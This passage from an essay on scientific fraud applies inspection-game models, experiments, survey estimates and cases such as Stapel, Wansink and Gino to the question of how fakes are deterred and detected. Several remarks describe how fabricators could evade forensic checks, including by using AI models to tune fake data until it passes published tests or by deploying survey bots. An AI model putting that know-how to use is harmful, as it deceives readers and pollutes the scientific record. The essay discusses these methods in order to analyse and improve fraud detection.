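The heavier penalty makes things slightly worse, because readers expose one fake in twenty instead of one in ten, and more fakes stay in the literature. Halving the gain from faking is no better. This complicates the calculations in the previous section, where narrowing the gap between positive and null results reduced the temptation to fake. It still does here, but readers respond by checking less. Fraud falls only in the bottom two rows. Making researchers share their data would lower k, and giving more credit to people who expose fakes would raise G.

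If checking is expensive enough, the equilibrium disappears. In the example, once k reaches 6, readers do not check even if researchers fake every failure. Researchers then turn all 50 failures into papers, and no penalty has any effect because nobody incurs it.

Conscience has a similar, perverse effect. Lacetera and Zirulia assume that scientists have no scruples, but suppose that 90% of researchers would never fake anything. In every 100 projects across the profession, five are failures by the other 10%. If they fake all five, one paper in eleven is fake, which is too few to justify a check that costs 2 and brings 12 only if it finds fraud. So readers trust every paper, and the unscrupulous can fake whenever they like. There is less fraud than in the original example, but only because most researchers are honest. A heavier penalty does not deter the rest, because nobody checks their papers.

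### Editors who have to check

In these examples a heavier penalty fails to reduce cheating because readers are free to stop checking. Lacetera and Zirulia therefore add an editor who commits to checking a fixed share of accepted papers before publication. If that share is at least B/(B + g), faking has no expected benefit and fraud ends.

In the example, the editor has to check 10% of papers. Raising the penalty g to 190 lowers that share to 5%, so a heavier penalty can again make up for less checking, as Becker argued. Halving the reward B instead lowers it to 5.3%. Both remedies work as long as the editor doesn't check less in response.

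But a commitment to check too few papers increases the number of undetected fakes. Suppose the editor checks 5% of papers without saying which. Readers know that some papers are already clean, so they check only about 5%, and a fake's total chance of exposure stays at 10%. Researchers now submit 10.5 fakes per 100 projects instead of 10. The editor and readers each catch about half a fake on average, which leaves about 9.5 undetected, up from 9. The number of undetected fakes rises towards 10 as the editor's share approaches 10%, then drops to zero at 10%.

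A few journals had tried something like this when Lacetera and Zirulia wrote. The *Journal of Cell Biology* screened every accepted manuscript, and *Nature Immunology* picked one accepted article at random before each issue. Both looked mainly for manipulated images. The theory depends on the chance that a check finds a given fake, so a journal that screens the images in every paper may still have a checking rate near zero for an invented spreadsheet.

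A commitment that works is also hard to keep up. An editor who checks a tenth of all papers for years and never finds a fraud could save money by stopping. If researchers expect the editor to stop, the original game applies again. Lacetera and Zirulia avoid this problem by assuming that the editor has no choice about checking. Real institutions would need a rule that is difficult to abandon quietly.

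### Which papers get checked

Lacetera and Zirulia also let researchers choose between radical projects, which could produce major results, and incremental ones, which make small improvements. Readers have more to gain from exposing a fake breakthrough, so they concentrate their checks there. Fraud can therefore be more common in incremental research while nearly all the known cases come from radical research. (Simonsohn's remark that people find fraud in top journals partly because they look there is an informal version of this.)

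In one of their examples, 40% of projects succeed and a radical paper is worth 89 to its author. When an incremental paper is worth 15, the researcher chooses radical work, some of which readers check, and about 10% of projects end in a published fake. When an incremental paper is worth 80, the researcher switches to incremental work, which nobody checks, and the share of published fakes rises to 12% of projects.

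Easier checking can backfire in the same way. In another example, checking becomes easier for both types of research, but only enough to make radical papers worth checking. The researcher moves to incremental work to avoid scrutiny, and published, undetected fakes rise from 24% of projects to 27%. Lacetera and Zirulia chose these numbers to show that this is possible. They prove that easier checking never increases undetected fraud if the researcher sticks to the same type of work, and few scientists seem likely to change fields to avoid people who might ask for their data.

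The model's prediction about stars is more troubling. A star's projects succeed more often, so a check is more likely to be wasted. Suppose a star's projects succeed 85% of the time and the other values are the same as in the main example. If the star fakes every failure, 15% of the star's papers are fake, and a check brings 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 on average but costs 2. Readers therefore never check. The star publishes 15 fakes per 100 projects and gets away with all of them, while the average scientist publishes 10 and gets away with 9. Stars have more reputation to lose, but that doesn't deter them if nobody checks their papers.

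This does not hold for every star, since one whose projects succeed 95% of the time has only five failures per hundred projects to fake. But it fits some famous cases, such as the psychologists Cyril Burt and Bruno Bettelheim, who were accused of fraud only after their deaths. It also fits Stapel's long run, but not how it ended, because Lacetera and Zirulia leave out whistleblowers.

Lacetera and Zirulia argue that pressure to publish may reduce fraud. Competition in a field raises both the gain from a paper and the gain from exposing a rival's fake. If B doubles to 20 in the example and G rises from 12 to 20, readers check 18% of papers instead of 10%, and the fake share falls from one in six to one in ten. The retraction data of Fanelli and colleagues seem to fit this kind of model.

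However, the whole improvement comes from the rise in G. Doubling B alone increases checking but doesn't reduce the number of fakes. Lacetera and Zirulia say that scientists get little recognition for replicating other people's work, so G probably doesn't rise much when a field becomes more competitive. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) presents a later model in which scientists choose how carefully to work. In that model, softening the pressure to publish leaves the quality of research unchanged. Making verification easier improves quality, although it can also discourage scientists from starting new projects.

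### Leaving it to somebody else

A real paper has more than one reader. If ten readers each had a separate 10% chance of spotting a fake, at least one would spot it 65% of the time. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, explains why detection can fall short of this. A fake that survives misleads every reader, so they all benefit when somebody exposes it, but each would prefer that somebody else did the work.

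In a version with the same B, g, k and p, a reader gains 3 from exposing a fake and loses 9 if a fake goes unexposed. With one reader, one paper in six (16.7%) is fake, as in the main example. With ten readers, each checks only about 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is still 10%, but the share of fakes rises to 17.9%.

That increase is small, and it stays small as long as the penalty is large compared with the gain. It becomes serious when the gain is large and the penalty small. If the gain B is 90 and the penalty g is 10, researchers are indifferent between cheating and honesty only when the chance of exposure is 90%, so each reader can count on the others to catch most fakes. The share of papers that are fake is still about 17% with a single reader, but it is 48% with ten.

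A heavier penalty can therefore reduce cheating when readers rely on one another to check. By Verbeck's formula, raising the penalty from 10 to 810 in that last case lowers the fake share back to about 18%. With a heavy penalty, a few checks are enough to keep researchers indifferent between faking and honest work. Each reader then expects little help from the others and is willing to check even when fakes are fairly rare. Tsebelis's claim that penalties leave the amount of cheating unchanged therefore applies to a single inspector, or a police force that acts like one.

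Verbeck also considers researchers who can choose how boldly to lie. A bold lie can be safer than a modest one, because a claimed breakthrough attracts more readers and each is more likely to rely on others to check it. An extra penalty for bold lies may offset this. Verbeck uses the idea to reinterpret evidence that retractions are more common among influential papers. Lacetera and Zirulia would say that modest fakes exist but nobody checks them. Verbeck suggests that modest fakes are rare, because a researcher who is going to cheat may as well make a bold claim. We can't tell from retractions which explanation is right, since they include only the fakes that somebody found.

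He concedes that a larger audience might also bring more credit for exposing a fake and more follow-up studies that fail, both of which would have the opposite effect. He suggests including some readers who are committed to a rival theory, because they will enjoy finding the mistake.

### A career of faking

The discussion so far has treated each paper separately, but credit from one paper brings jobs, grants and students, which help produce the next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argues that this can make fraud worthwhile even when each fraudulent paper, considered alone, is expected to do the researcher more harm than good. He counts knowingly sloppy research as fraud, as well as invented data.

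*The Scientific Ponzi Scheme* (Zollman 2019) starts with a researcher who has a dull result and could doctor it. An honest paper earns 1 unit of credit per period. A doctored paper earns 3 per period until somebody discovers the fraud, which has a 25% chance of happening in each period, and −1 per period after that. Counting in whole periods, the doctored paper earns 3 in the first, an average of 2 in the second and 1.25 in the third, and by the sixth it loses credit on average. By the seventh, the honest paper has earned more in total. A researcher who looks far enough ahead, and considers only this paper, will be honest.

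If credit also brings resources, a faker can use an early lead to produce more fakes, which bring in more credit before the first one collapses. Over the career Zollman simulates, habitual fraud then earns more than honesty, even though the chance of discovery and the punishment are unchanged. Like a Ponzi scheme, it eventually fails, but someone who cares little about the distant future may still prefer it. Outcomes also vary widely, and some of Zollman's simulated frauds still look like superstars after a long time.

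Zollman's example is Brian Wansink, a Cornell food researcher famous for work on how things like bowl size affect how much people eat. Other researchers had cited him more than 28,000 times, and he wrote two bestsellers and sat on a White House panel. In 2016 he published a blog post praising a graduate student who had taken a dataset with no significant results and searched it until she found some. Critics then found impossible numbers in his other papers. Cornell concluded that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. Journals retracted six of his papers in one day, and he resigned. Zollman doesn't claim to know whether Wansink understood what he was doing wrong. But fame brought Wansink the resources for more bad research, and without the blog post he might have continued for years.

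Heesen (2024), in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*, studies a related model in which papers arrive at random and earning credit makes later papers arrive faster. The model covers questionable research practices as well as fabrication. An honest paper earns 1 unit of credit a year, and a dishonest one earns 1.25. Dishonest papers are exposed at a rate of 1/4 a year, compared with 1/6 for honest papers that turn out to be wrong. After exposure, a dishonest paper loses half a unit of credit a year, while an honest one stops earning credit.

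Over five years, a single paper published at the start earns an honest researcher 3.39 on average and a dishonest one 2.49. Once credit feeds back into productivity, the honest researcher is only slightly ahead, with an average total of 21.52 against 21.28.

But academic careers depend on clearing hurdles such as getting a first job or tenure, and someone who falls just short gets nothing. Dishonesty makes the outcome more variable, which helps when the hurdle is high. With a hurdle of 30, the honest researcher succeeds 24.2% of the time and the dishonest one 26.6%. With a hurdle of 50, the figures are 2.1% and 3.5%. Heesen also reports a small advantage for dishonesty with a hurdle of 25, but the difference is only half a percentage point over 10,000 simulated careers and could be due to chance.

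Heesen says these numbers are arbitrary, so he tried thousands of combinations. When dishonest papers earned 10% more credit than honest ones, dishonesty had the higher average in 17% of combinations. When they earned 60% more, it did in over 99%. He also proves that, whatever the penalty and the exposure rate, a large enough premium for dishonest papers makes dishonesty the better choice. This theorem supports the case for reducing the reward, because a penalty that works today will stop working if the premium for exciting results keeps growing.

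Heesen's researchers, like those in Smaldino and McElreath's argument about selection, do not need to calculate anything, because the hurdles favour people whose habits happen to clear them. The most successful careers in his simulations belong to cheats who got lucky. He warns against accusing any real person on this basis, and says the idea is very hard to test because nobody has a sample of undiscovered fraud.

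Zollman and Heesen both treat the chance of exposure as fixed, an assumption Tsebelis objects to. If readers respond to how tempting cheating is, they should check the work of habitual cheats more often as the rewards grow. That depends on whether they can tell that the temptation has grown, and a rising star's colleagues may notice the success without recognizing the added temptation.

### What people do in the laboratory

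The inspection game assumes that players can work out what would leave an opponent indifferent and then behave randomly at exactly that rate. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut (2009) introduced an experiment to test whether people come close to this. His later work describes the result as confirming that heavier punishment leads to fewer inspections rather than fewer crimes.

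A second 2009 paper, Rauhut and Junker's *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, complicates this with two experiments on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could pay 5 points to look at one person's decision and earned 10 if it was a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds in which a caught thief lost 6 points and 15 in which a caught thief lost 25. One experiment started with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one, to separate the effect of punishment from that of practice.

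In theory, people should steal half the time under both punishments, since the theft rate depends only on the inspector's cost and reward (5/10). The heavier punishment should instead cut inspections from 83% (5/6) to 20% (5/25). Inspections actually fell by less than that, and theft fell too, with punishment affecting theft more than inspection. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not fully rational. Thieves respond to their own risk, as Becker assumed, and inspectors are slow to inspect less when theft falls.

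This experiment is the best evidence for heavier penalties in this debate, but it has limits as a guide to research. Its inspectors found out after every round whether their subject had stolen, even if they hadn't looked. Journal readers never find out about the fakes they didn't check. Because they can't see that fraud has fallen, they have less reason to cut back on checking, so a heavy penalty might work for longer in science than in the laboratory. But they also can't see that fraud has risen, so they may not start checking when they should.

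Six years later, Rauhut (2015) tested the theory's other prediction, that paying inspectors more should reduce crime without increasing inspection. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, an experiment with 200 participants, stronger rewards for inspectors did reduce theft, but they also increased inspection because inspectors responded to their own pay. Rewarding people who expose fakes is therefore the one policy here that both the theory and the experiments support.

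### When a penalty changes what checkers gain

Chiarini and Marzano object to Tsebelis on other grounds. His result assumes that the fine affects the offender's payoffs but not the inspector's, which they say is unrealistic. In their example, tax evasion, the agency collects the fine. In equilibrium, the share of taxpayers who evade equals the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the tax and fine it recovers. If an audit costs 10 and recovers 50 in tax plus a fine of 50, 10% of taxpayers evade. If the fine rises to 150, 5% evade.

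They also doubt that anyone plays a mixed strategy, since a player who is indifferent has no reason to choose the right frequency. They prefer a version in which each player has small private costs that the other side can't see, and does whatever is best given those costs. This is a more believable account of behaviour, but it doesn't strengthen the case for heavier penalties because, as they show, the frequencies approach those of the original mixed equilibrium as the private differences shrink. Their point about linked payoffs is the one that bears on whether heavier penalties reduce cheating.

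In a workplace experiment, *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for workers who shirked with bonuses for workers who complied. Standard theory predicts that fines will reduce shirking in this setting, because an employer who collects the fine has more reason to inspect, and that bonuses will increase it, because an employer who has to pay a bonus has less. Fines did deter shirking, as predicted. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a briefing on the research by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although the workers themselves earned less than when there were no fines.

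The comparison with tax is loose because nobody pays scientists a share of a disgraced colleague's salary. But a heavier penalty could still raise G, the reader's gain from exposing a fake, if ending a famous career brings the critic more attention. In the main example, raising G from 12 to 15 would cut the fake share from 16.7% to 13.3%.

Zollman gives a reason to expect the opposite. Scientists often know one another, and a researcher whose failed replication would destroy a friend's career might not publish it. He also worries that fraud is hard to tell from honest error, even in a case as thoroughly investigated as Wansink's. The harsher the penalty, the more certain everyone will want to be before accusing anyone, and the extra work raises k. If a harsher penalty lowered G from 12 to 10 and raised k from 2 to 2.5, the share of fake papers would rise from one in six to one in four.

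## How likely is a fabricator to be caught?

Every threshold in the last two sections depends on d, the chance that a fake is detected. Nobody can measure d directly, because an undetected fake looks like an honest paper. The best available way to estimate it is to compare the number of researchers who admit to faking with the number of known cases.

### What researchers admit

Daniele Fanelli (2009) pooled surveys about research misconduct in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, with a margin of error from 0.9% to 4.5%. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified results, but this doesn't measure how many scientists falsify results, because several people can know of the same colleague. Fewer people admitted misconduct when the question used the words "fabrication"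 or "falsification". Perhaps blunt wording discourages guilty people from admitting it, or perhaps vague wording picks up people who did something milder.

A later survey of academics in the Netherlands produced a much higher figure. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,813 completed questionnaires and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2% had falsified it, and about 8% had done at least one of the two. Only about a fifth of those invited took part.

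The Dutch team used a technique called randomised response, which protects people who confess. In a simple version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, answers yes on a one and no on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. No single yes proves that someone cheated, but the researchers know how many forced answers to expect and can subtract them.

The method's weakness is that it can count careless respondents as fabricators. In the die version, suppose nobody has ever faked anything but one respondent in 20 ignores the instructions and ticks an answer at random. The calculation would then give a fabrication rate of 2.5%. Nobody knows how many of the Dutch respondents were careless, but an estimate of 4% is low enough for an error of this size to matter.

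In the survey, respondents who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had about 40% lower odds of reporting that they had committed it. Fear of detection may have kept them honest, or people who had cheated successfully may have learned how little reviewers notice.

### From admissions to a value of d

American biomedical research offers a rough comparison. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US health department, has announced roughly ten findings of misconduct a year. The National Institutes of Health says its grants support more than 300,000 researchers. If Fanelli's 2% applies to them, about 6,000 have faked something. If they have worked for 15 years on average, about 400 start faking each year. Ten findings a year would then put d at about 2.5%.

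The estimated chance of being caught is much lower with the Dutch figure. Eight per cent of 300,000 is 24,000 people in three years, and ORI makes about 30 findings in that time, or one for every 800 people. Over thirty years of faking, or ten such periods, the chance of being caught is about 1.2%.

Under the break-even rule, the loss from exposure has to be 39 times the gain if the chance of being caught is 2.5%, about 80 times if it is 1.2%, and about 800 times if it is one in 800.

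These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of five or more. Universities quietly ease out some fabricators without ORI hearing about it, so the true d is probably higher than ORI's findings imply. The surveys count someone who once slightly altered a number the same as someone who invented dozens of studies, though the second is far more likely to be investigated. People who answer surveys about research integrity may also not be typical.

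Retractions are more numerous but no easier to use for estimating how many fabricators are caught. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to Richard Van Noorden's count for *Nature*, and the share of papers retracted has passed 0.2%. Some of those papers contained honest mistakes, and a single fabricator can account for dozens of them. Even if every retracted paper were fake and only 2% of all papers were fake, journals would be retracting only about one fake in ten.

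A single value of d also can't describe both occasional and habitual cheats. If each fake paper had a separate 1% chance of exposure, a person who faked one would have a 99% chance of escaping, while Stapel, who faked 55, would have had a 42% chance of at least one being exposed. One exposure usually leads people to check the person's other papers. Habitual fabricators are therefore much more likely to be caught than a graduate student who fakes one result to finish a thesis, but the surveys suggest that there are many more occasional fabricators.

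### How fakes come to light

As is typical, the people who exposed Stapel worked close to him. Insiders can notice that no study took place, which readers of the finished paper cannot see. This way of catching fabricators fails when a fabricator works alone, or when the people who notice depend on the fabricator for a job.

Images are the easiest thing for outsiders to check. Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, reported on a visual search of 20,621 papers. About 3.8% contained problematic figures, such as the same photograph used for two different experiments, and at least half of those looked deliberate. Software can now do much of this searching, but it helps only in fields that publish images, and a newly generated image has no original for the software to match.

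Forensic statisticians look for numbers that real data would be unlikely to produce. The simplest test needs only the reported average and the number of respondents. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. Other tests need the underlying data. *Data-NoMAD* (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025) describes how critics discredited Michael LaCour and Donald Green's 2014 *Science* study of political canvassing. Respondents had supposedly rated their feelings from 0 to 100. The starting scores closely matched those of an existing national survey, and the later ones lacked the clusters at 0, 50 and 100 that real people produce, apparently because somebody had added random noise to the starting scores.

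Future fabricators can learn what to avoid from each detection of this kind. As Gordon and colleagues point out, they now know to preserve the pile-ups. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reported signs of tampering in a hidden file inside an Excel workbook, so a fabricator who has read about it will post the data in a plainer format without hidden files.

Small alterations to data may be impossible to detect. In a hypothetical example from Gordon and colleagues, 100 people watch either a negative political advert or a clothing advert and then say whether they will vote. The two groups differ by 10 percentage points, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Changing four answers from yes to no in one group widens the gap to 19 points and lowers p to 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. I doubt any statistical test would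 pick out those four answers.

Asking for raw data makes fabrication much easier to detect. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, John Carlisle (2021) reviewed trials submitted to the journal he helped edit. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet of individual patients' data contained false data, compared with 2% of the 373 trials without one. This gap exaggerates the effect of having raw data, because the journal requested some spreadsheets when it was already suspicious, and the judgements were his own. Even so, a reader who sees only the published summary probably misses most fakes.

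Many authors don't produce raw data when asked. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa (2020), the editor of *Molecular Brain*, reports in *No raw data, no science* that he asked for raw data on 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. The authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data they sent were inadequate. Some authors had probably kept poor records rather than faked anything, but he could not tell which.

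### Francesca Gino and Data Colada

Francesca Gino was a prominent professor at Harvard Business School who studied dishonesty. She denies faking data, and no court has decided whether she did. Her case shows how long an accusation can take to resolve and how heavily it can burden the accusers.

The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, told Harvard in July 2021 that they believed Francesca Gino had manipulated data in several studies (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*), four by the blog's own count (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024, *Our (First?) Day In Court*). Harvard investigated for about a year and a half and concluded that she had committed misconduct. In June 2023 it put her on leave, and the blog published its evidence. The dean also took away her named professorship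 and required her to ask journals for retractions.

That August, Gino sued Harvard, the dean and the three bloggers for $25 million, alleging defamation and gender discrimination (Fortune, 2023). In September 2024 the judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the defamation claims and the claim that Harvard and the bloggers had conspired against her, according to Poets & Quants (2024), a news site about business schools. Gino later dropped the bloggers from the case. They asked the court to make her pay their legal bills, and in July 2025 Joun refused. He had found her defamation claims "weak" but saw no proof of bad faith (Poets & Quants, 2025).

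Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, the first time it had done this to a professor since it formalised its tenure rules about eighty years earlier. It then countersued her, alleging that she gave Harvard a falsified dataset to clear her name and backdated the file to 2010 (Poets & Quants, 2025). Gino denies the allegation.

The evidence on that file shows how much work a contested case can take. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) reviews a 42-page report by Harvard's forensic expert. Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024, and only the 2024 copy contained the disputed file. Excel recorded the last save as 23 September 2023, but the computer's own catalogue gave July 2010. Copying a file can make the catalogue date later than Excel's date but not earlier, so the expert concluded that somebody had changed the catalogue date by hand. The laptop's log showed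 the file arriving from a USB drive and replacing an older file of the same name.

According to the same report, a research assistant emailed Gino the finished data from the original experiment on a Friday afternoon in July 2010. By Sunday afternoon Gino had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many changed values. Simonsohn argues that this left too little time for anyone else to have made the changes. Gino says in an affidavit that the disputed file is genuine and that she found it in 2023 among materials from her old office.

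On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims and cancelled a trial due in December. The claims included breach of contract and sex discrimination (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). Joun found that Harvard's sanctions had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*), but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

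Gino has since asked the court to reconsider its ruling on the contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that there is no final judgment yet. Harvard's countersuit and its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed are still pending.

Harvard's policy normally bars allegations about work more than six years old, and three of the four papers in Gino's case dated from 2012, 2014 and 2015. Harvard accepted the allegations because she had cited those papers more recently. Under a strict six-year limit, d for a careful cheat would fall to zero after the sixth year, however good the evidence.

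She lost her tenure almost four years after the complaint and 13 years after the oldest paper. If Harvard is right, she had most of a decade of success before anyone reported her.

The bloggers spent 13 months as defendants in a $25 million lawsuit over claims that the judge thought weak, and could not recover their costs. They were established professors with a large readership, and supporters raised several hundred thousand dollars for their defence. A graduate student with the same evidence might reasonably have kept quiet. In the inspection game, the risk of a lawsuit lowers G, the reader's gain from exposing a fake. If exposure is worth 12 but brings a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs 40, G falls to 10, and the share of fake papers in the main example rises from one in six to one in five.

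### Paper mills

Data Colada spent months on a handful of papers. Paper mills produce thousands of fakes, so the people looking for them instead search for shared images, odd phrases and suspicious patterns of authorship.

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (PNAS, 2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues assembled a large collection of these suspect papers. They estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. Retractions doubled only about every 3.3 years. On those trends, they expected that only about a quarter of the suspected papers would ever be retracted.

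A quarter is the chance of retraction for a paper that somebody already suspects. It is ten times the 2.5% from ORI's findings, and at that rate a loss of three times the gain would be enough to deter fabrication. But if investigators notice half of a mill's output, the chance for any one paper is an eighth, and the loss needed is seven times the gain.

The calculation also applies to the wrong person. The customer who bought a place on the author list suffers the retraction, while the mill has its money and can sell another paper. Deterring the mill would take action against the business, or against the editors who let its papers through, and the growth in numbers shows that the present risk to either isn't enough. (Mills have also overwhelmed some journals, a problem tied up with how publishers earn their money.)

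### What AI has made cheaper

Inventing a dataset that would survive inspection used to take some statistical skill. In 2023, Andrea Taloni and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to invent data for a clinical trial of two kinds of cornea surgery. It produced records for 300 eyes showing that one operation was better. Two specialists who checked the data for *Nature* had little trouble seeing that it was fake. Many patients had names that did not match their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

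A fabricator today would have less trouble than Stapel, who had to fill in his own spreadsheets. AI models in late 2026 can write and run code for hours, so a fabricator can ask one to apply every published forensic test to fake data and revise the data until they pass. It can also write the analysis scripts, the lab notes and the replies to reviewers.

AI can also fake survey participants. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch bots and careless people. A researcher could use something similar to fill a real survey with invented answers that support the hypothesis.

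Checking has become cheaper too. Early in 2025, *Nature* described two projects that used language models to look for errors in papers, for between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. Such tools can read far more papers than human volunteers, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 papers in 1,000 are fake, and a tool flags 80% of the fakes and 10% of the honest papers. It would flag 16 fakes and 98 honest papers, so about six in seven accusations based on its flags would be wrong. The tool would still be very useful for choosing which papers to read, because a human checker would have to read only about seven flagged papers to find a fake, compared with 50 papers picked at random.

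Faking and checking are both getting easier, but the two changes probably don't cancel out. A new fake can use the latest methods to get past the latest tests, which favours the cheat at publication. But published papers stay the same while the tests improve, and anyone can run next year's tools on a paper from 2012. So AI may be lowering the chance of catching future fakes while raising the chance of catching old ones. Anyone who has been faking for years should worry about being caught later, but that risk deters only people who expect it when they cheat.

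### Receipts, posted data and tamper records

Some proposals would make it easier to check whether data are fake. Simonsohn notes that his university reimburses him for tacos at a conference only if he has a receipt, but journals take his word for how he collected his data. He wants authors to document where and when each study ran, which assistant ran it and how to reach them, and how participants were paid. Readers would trust these records until they had a reason to check them.

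Documents of this kind helped discredit the canvassing study. Critics called the company that had supposedly run the survey and learned that it had never heard of the named employee and couldn't have done the work. Checking receipts would have exposed Stapel quickly too, because the schools he claimed to visit could have said that nobody came. But it would not expose anyone who ran a real study and then altered the results, as Harvard says happened with Gino's tax experiment, in which the assistant, participants and payments were all real.

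Simonsohn also wants journals to require authors to post their data, materials and code. He thinks the canvassing paper would probably have survived, and Stapel would probably have escaped detection, if no one had seen the raw data. Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia* supports this view. But posted data exposes only careless fakes, and it can't reveal rows that a researcher deleted before posting.

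Data-NoMAD, a tool built by Gordon and colleagues, is designed to detect changes made to online survey data after a researcher downloads them. At the first download, it computes a "hash" for each column, a short string of characters that changes completely if any entry changes. It stores the hashes, not the data. Anyone can later run the published dataset through the tool to see which columns were altered, added or deleted. Researchers can still drop columns that identify people, and they can clean the data in a published script that others can follow.

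Such a record would reveal the four changed votes in the imaginary experiment, which statistics would not. If someone had made one for the data that Gino's assistant sent in 2010, checking whether the published version matched would not have required a forensic examination of a laptop.

The tool would miss any falsification done before the download. On some platforms a researcher can edit or delete responses first, and a confederate (or one of Westwood's bots) can fill in the survey repeatedly. The tool works with only two survey platforms so far, so it can't check data from blood tests or microscopes. A fabricator can also decline to use it unless journals make it compulsory.

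Trusted hardware can certify only that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular output. Part of a computer's processor runs the program in isolation and issues a cryptographic certificate of the result. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, suggests that authors run their analysis this way on a rented cloud machine and send the journal the certificate. Some journals now employ data editors to rerun the code, and *Management Science* has introduced a $79 submission fee to help pay for such checks. In a pilot of Li's method, high-school interns with no experience of the technology reran published analyses from that journal. Most succeeded, at a cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. The method also works with confidential data, which journals often exempt from checking.

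The certificate would catch authors whose reported numbers do not come from their own data, including those who typed a better result into the table. It would miss fabricated data, because the certified program runs on an invented spreadsheet just as it does on a real one. Li also says that a certificate does not show that the code follows the method in the paper. I think it is a good replacement for data editors but a weak defence against fraud, and that a reader who takes it as a sign that the study is genuine would be worse off than before.

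### Bounties

All of these tools make checking easier, but somebody still has to do it, and readers tend to leave that to one another. Chris Said, who writes about incentives in science, proposes paying them to check. He points out in *Bounty hunters for science* (2024) that short sellers, investors who profit when a company's shares fall, helped uncover two prominent cases of suspected image manipulation in Alzheimer's research. In one case, they were paying the scientist who found the problems.

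He proposes copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information brings in. The government would do the same for insiders who report scientific fraud, and the money it recovers would cover the cost. He also suggests that philanthropists pay $200 to $500 for identifying each influential paper whose authors departed from their pre-registered plan without saying so.

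Rewarding people who expose fraud raises G directly, an approach that both the theory and Rauhut's experiments support. Which cases it covers depends on how the reward is designed. Short sellers read papers that move a share price, and few papers in social psychology do. A share of recovered money is worth nothing when there was no grant to recover. Stapel fabricated data alone, so rewards for insiders would have done little until his students became suspicious and had something to report.

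Bounties could also produce more false accusations. Gordon and colleagues warn that a wrongful accusation can do a scholar irreversible damage, and that somebody ambitious enough to fake data might be willing to accuse a rival falsely. Paying only for proven cases would help, but accusers would then wait years for the money.

### The National Academies' report on retractions

Even when somebody complains, journals can take years to act. A committee of the US National Academies addressed this in *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* (2026). On 19 November, the Academies postponed the report's release after learning that some references gave the wrong first names for authors. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were real, but staff had added references during revision and nobody had made a final check. The Academies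 rescheduled publication for 24 November, and the full text is now online.

The committee wants journals to assess a complaint within 4 weeks, attach a notice to the paper within 12 and finish investigating within 25, according to a summary by the French research-information service LaLIST, *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026). However, 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, describes 12 weeks as the target for completing most reviews. In its existing guidelines, COPE asks only for a prompt response.

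Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to 文, or three years on average according to the French summary, which adds that generative AI is making the delay worse. Nobody knows how much of that time passes before anyone complains, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem. The committee wants them to start disclosing this. Deadlines shorten only the time after a complaint and don't catch fakes that nobody has questioned, so the committee also tells journals to audit their back issues and watch the websites where critics post.

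The other main recommendation, in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, is that editors should decide whether a paper is reliable without waiting for a university to decide whether anyone is guilty. Simonsohn proposed the same thing in 2015. He argued that a journal should retract a paper if reasonable experts would conclude that the study didn't happen as described or was excessively sloppy, and that employers can work out why. Under this rule, a paper would be retracted if its author promised to share the data and then said they were lost. Accusers would also have less to prove, since showing that a dataset is impossible is much easier than showing who made it so.

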